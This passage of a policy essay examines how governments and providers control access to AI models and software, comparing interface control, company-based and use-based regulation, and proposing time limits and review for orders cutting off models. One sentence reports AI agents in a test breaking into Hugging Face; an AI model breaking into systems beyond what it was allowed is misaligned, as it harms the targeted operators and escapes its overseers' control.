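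Two cases from 2025 had already shown how foreign sanctions can affect users through their software supplier. In May the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The court later planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. In July Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU, but not India, sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

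The June 2026 order did the same with AI models. A Portuguese court could have done little for the firm in Lisbon, because Anthropic faced criminal charges at home if it disobeyed the order.

Open-weight models undermine control through interfaces, but they also protect a country without its own frontier developer, because nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy. Its government may reasonably refuse to help restrict these models, even if it shares American worries about misuse. The protection is incomplete, since the country still needs enough chips to run the models.

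### Laws that force interfaces open

Governments can also stop gatekeepers from refusing access. For example, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in January 2018, requires banks to let licensed outside companies read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. Banks cannot make this access depend on a contract with the outside company. The Lisbon firm could therefore authorise a licensed service to check which customers had paid, even if its bank sold a competing product.

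The directive moves the decision about which outside companies to admit from the bank to a public authority. Each company needs a licence or registration from a national regulator and identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate. A bank may still refuse a company, but only for documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access. It must normally tell the customer why and report the refusal to the regulator, which can overrule the bank. If similar rules covered shopping agents, Amazon could block an agent that hid its identity or stole passwords, but would have to justify blocking one that behaved properly.

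The EU's competition authorities have taken up the same question for AI assistants. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026, while its own assistant remained in the app. Meta said such chatbots strained systems built for businesses to talk to their customers. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion, and in February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures in the rest of the European Economic Area. In March Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for twelve months in return for a fee.

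A duty to admit rivals is not enough if Meta can set the fee, because it can set it high enough to keep small competitors out. A regulator that opens an interface may therefore soon have to regulate the fee as well.

For Android, the Commission relied on the Digital Markets Act, which obliges a few very large platforms to give rivals free access to certain functions. In January 2026 it opened proceedings, with six months allowed, to specify how Google must let other companies' AI assistants use the Android features available to its own assistant, Gemini. Such rules take time because an assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps can do a lot of damage. The act lets Google take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system, which leaves room for argument over each measure.

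Requiring providers to open their APIs can conflict with safety checks. A provider that must admit every licensed customer has less freedom to drop one it distrusts. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have cited xAI's distillation as a reason to refuse SpaceX. The payment directive handles this conflict by letting the bank refuse first and having the regulator review the refusal afterwards. The same arrangement could work for model APIs if the regulator had staff able to judge the evidence.

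### Rules on companies and rules on uses

Interface control requires an access point that few can avoid, but other kinds of regulation apply rules elsewhere. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that law should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful models. Rules would apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, and would govern its practices as a whole, including how it tests models and protects them from theft.

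Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the alternatives have weaknesses. Compute thresholds become outdated, as other critics have also argued. Rules on uses burden the many businesses that adopt AI and may miss dangers that arise inside the developer before any customer gets the model. Interface checks can miss those dangers too. OpenAI's gateway has no effect on a model that the company's own staff are running in a test, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test.

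California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly follows this approach. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. This spares small developers, but it would also spare one that made a dangerous model cheaply.

Use-based rules apply to whoever uses AI. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and will impose duties on employers that use AI to choose job applicants. If the Lisbon firm's agent started sending threatening letters to people who owe nothing, Portuguese authorities could fine the firm under existing consumer and data protection law, whether the text came from Claude, Kimi or a model on the firm's own computer. They would not need help from Washington or access to the provider's logs, although the logs would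 make the case easier to prove.

| Approach | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface control | Provider, cloud company or chip seller | The government with power over that gatekeeper | Downloaded models and uses that look harmless at the gate |
| Company-based rules | The largest developers | Mainly the developer's home government | Small developers and what customers do later |
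| Use-based rules | The business or person using AI | The country where the use takes place | Offenders who are abroad or hidden, and harm that nobody can undo |

For most everyday harms, including unfair hiring, bad medical advice and fraud by registered businesses, use-based rules are the best of the three, because authorities can reach the offender and a fine afterwards can still do some good. They are much weaker against a criminal abroad who uses a model to attack a hospital. In such cases, a country without frontier developers depends on foreign gatekeepers and foreign company law, unless it can bargain over access to its own market. The EU can do this because it has some 450 million consumers, but Portugal alone probably could not.

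### Records, rivals and the cost of checking

A gatekeeper that checks requests also collects information that other people will want. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in their copyright lawsuit. The users who wrote those messages were not parties to the case. Governments can obtain such data more directly. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that American providers must hand over data under a valid warrant or other legal order even when they store it abroad, so moving the Lisbon firm's logs to a data centre in Frankfurt would not by itself protect them.

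Farrell and Newman distinguish between monitoring a hub and denying access to it. A government that rarely denies anyone access can still learn a great deal from the hub's records, and safeguards that apply only when somebody loses access would not limit this surveillance. Deleting records sooner limits it more than rules on who may see them, since nobody can demand records that no longer exist. But it also makes a job spread over several months harder to detect.

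Mandatory checks can also favour the largest providers because they impose fixed costs. If an identity system cost a hypothetical €3 million a year to run, a provider with 10 million customers would pay 30 cents per customer, while one with 30,000 would pay €100. A small provider might leave the market or buy the service from a larger rival. Governments could reduce the gap by exempting ordinary uses or funding a shared verification service.

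Controlling AI through access points works best when few companies run them. A regulator that relies on this control benefits from the concentration that competition authorities want to reduce, and may come to protect it. The companies benefit too, because a government that needs their cooperation has a reason to treat them well. On 26 June, Commerce restored access to Mythos for a list of more than 100 established American institutions. A new company that could have used the model in the same way was not on the list, and there were no published criteria for joining it.

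### Orders that people can challenge

In 2003, Zittrain asked officials to document their blocking orders so that people could contest them, and critics of the June order asked for much the same. The usual proposals are published orders, time limits and independent review. Governments have used all three elsewhere, and their experience suggests how these measures might work for AI.

In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an asset freeze against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a supporter of terrorism, because nobody had shown him the evidence or let him answer it. The judges accepted that warning him beforehand would have let him move the money, but required officials to give him the reasons afterwards. They left the freeze in force for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure. The following year, the UN Security Council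 created an ombudsperson to review requests from people on its list.

An order against a hosted model could follow the same sequence. The government would act first if the danger was urgent, give the provider written reasons within a few days, and publish a version of them without the technical details that might help an attacker. The order would lapse after a fixed period unless an independent body renewed it. With a 14-day limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June, and Commerce would have had to defend it in writing or let Fable return.

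Officials may object that a deadline would let the company wait for the order to lapse. That is a reason to allow renewals, but the government should have to show each time that the danger remains. Officials may also object that judges cannot assess a jailbreak. Judges can appoint experts, but the most obvious American ones, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work for the same department that issued the June order. A review body would need testers who do not report to the officials whose decisions they examine.

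Time limits also reduce secrecy. American courts used to let prosecutors bar technology companies from telling customers about demands for their data, often indefinitely. Microsoft sued over the practice in 2016, and the next year the Justice Department told prosecutors to seek such orders for no more than a year except in exceptional circumstances. A similar limit on private "is informed" letters would let customers eventually learn why they had lost a service.

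Private refusals need a simpler procedure. A provider could owe every business customer a reason, a minimum notice period except in cases of serious misuse, and an appeal to someone outside the company. This would have been a small burden on OpenAI in the Cursor dispute, because it had already given reasons and 76 days' notice. It would matter much more to the solo developer whose identity card did not match the language of the account.

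Foreign customers are the hardest to protect, since the government that issues the order owes them the least. One partial precedent is the Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created in 2022 to hear complaints from Europeans about American surveillance, after the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on data transfers. Europeans complain through their national data protection authority, and a special advocate argues their side. The court sits within the executive branch and does not tell complainants whether they were under surveillance. The United States agreed to it because American companies needed a lawful way to bring European data into the country. Europe would need comparable leverage to get a similar right of appeal against orders that cut off a model.
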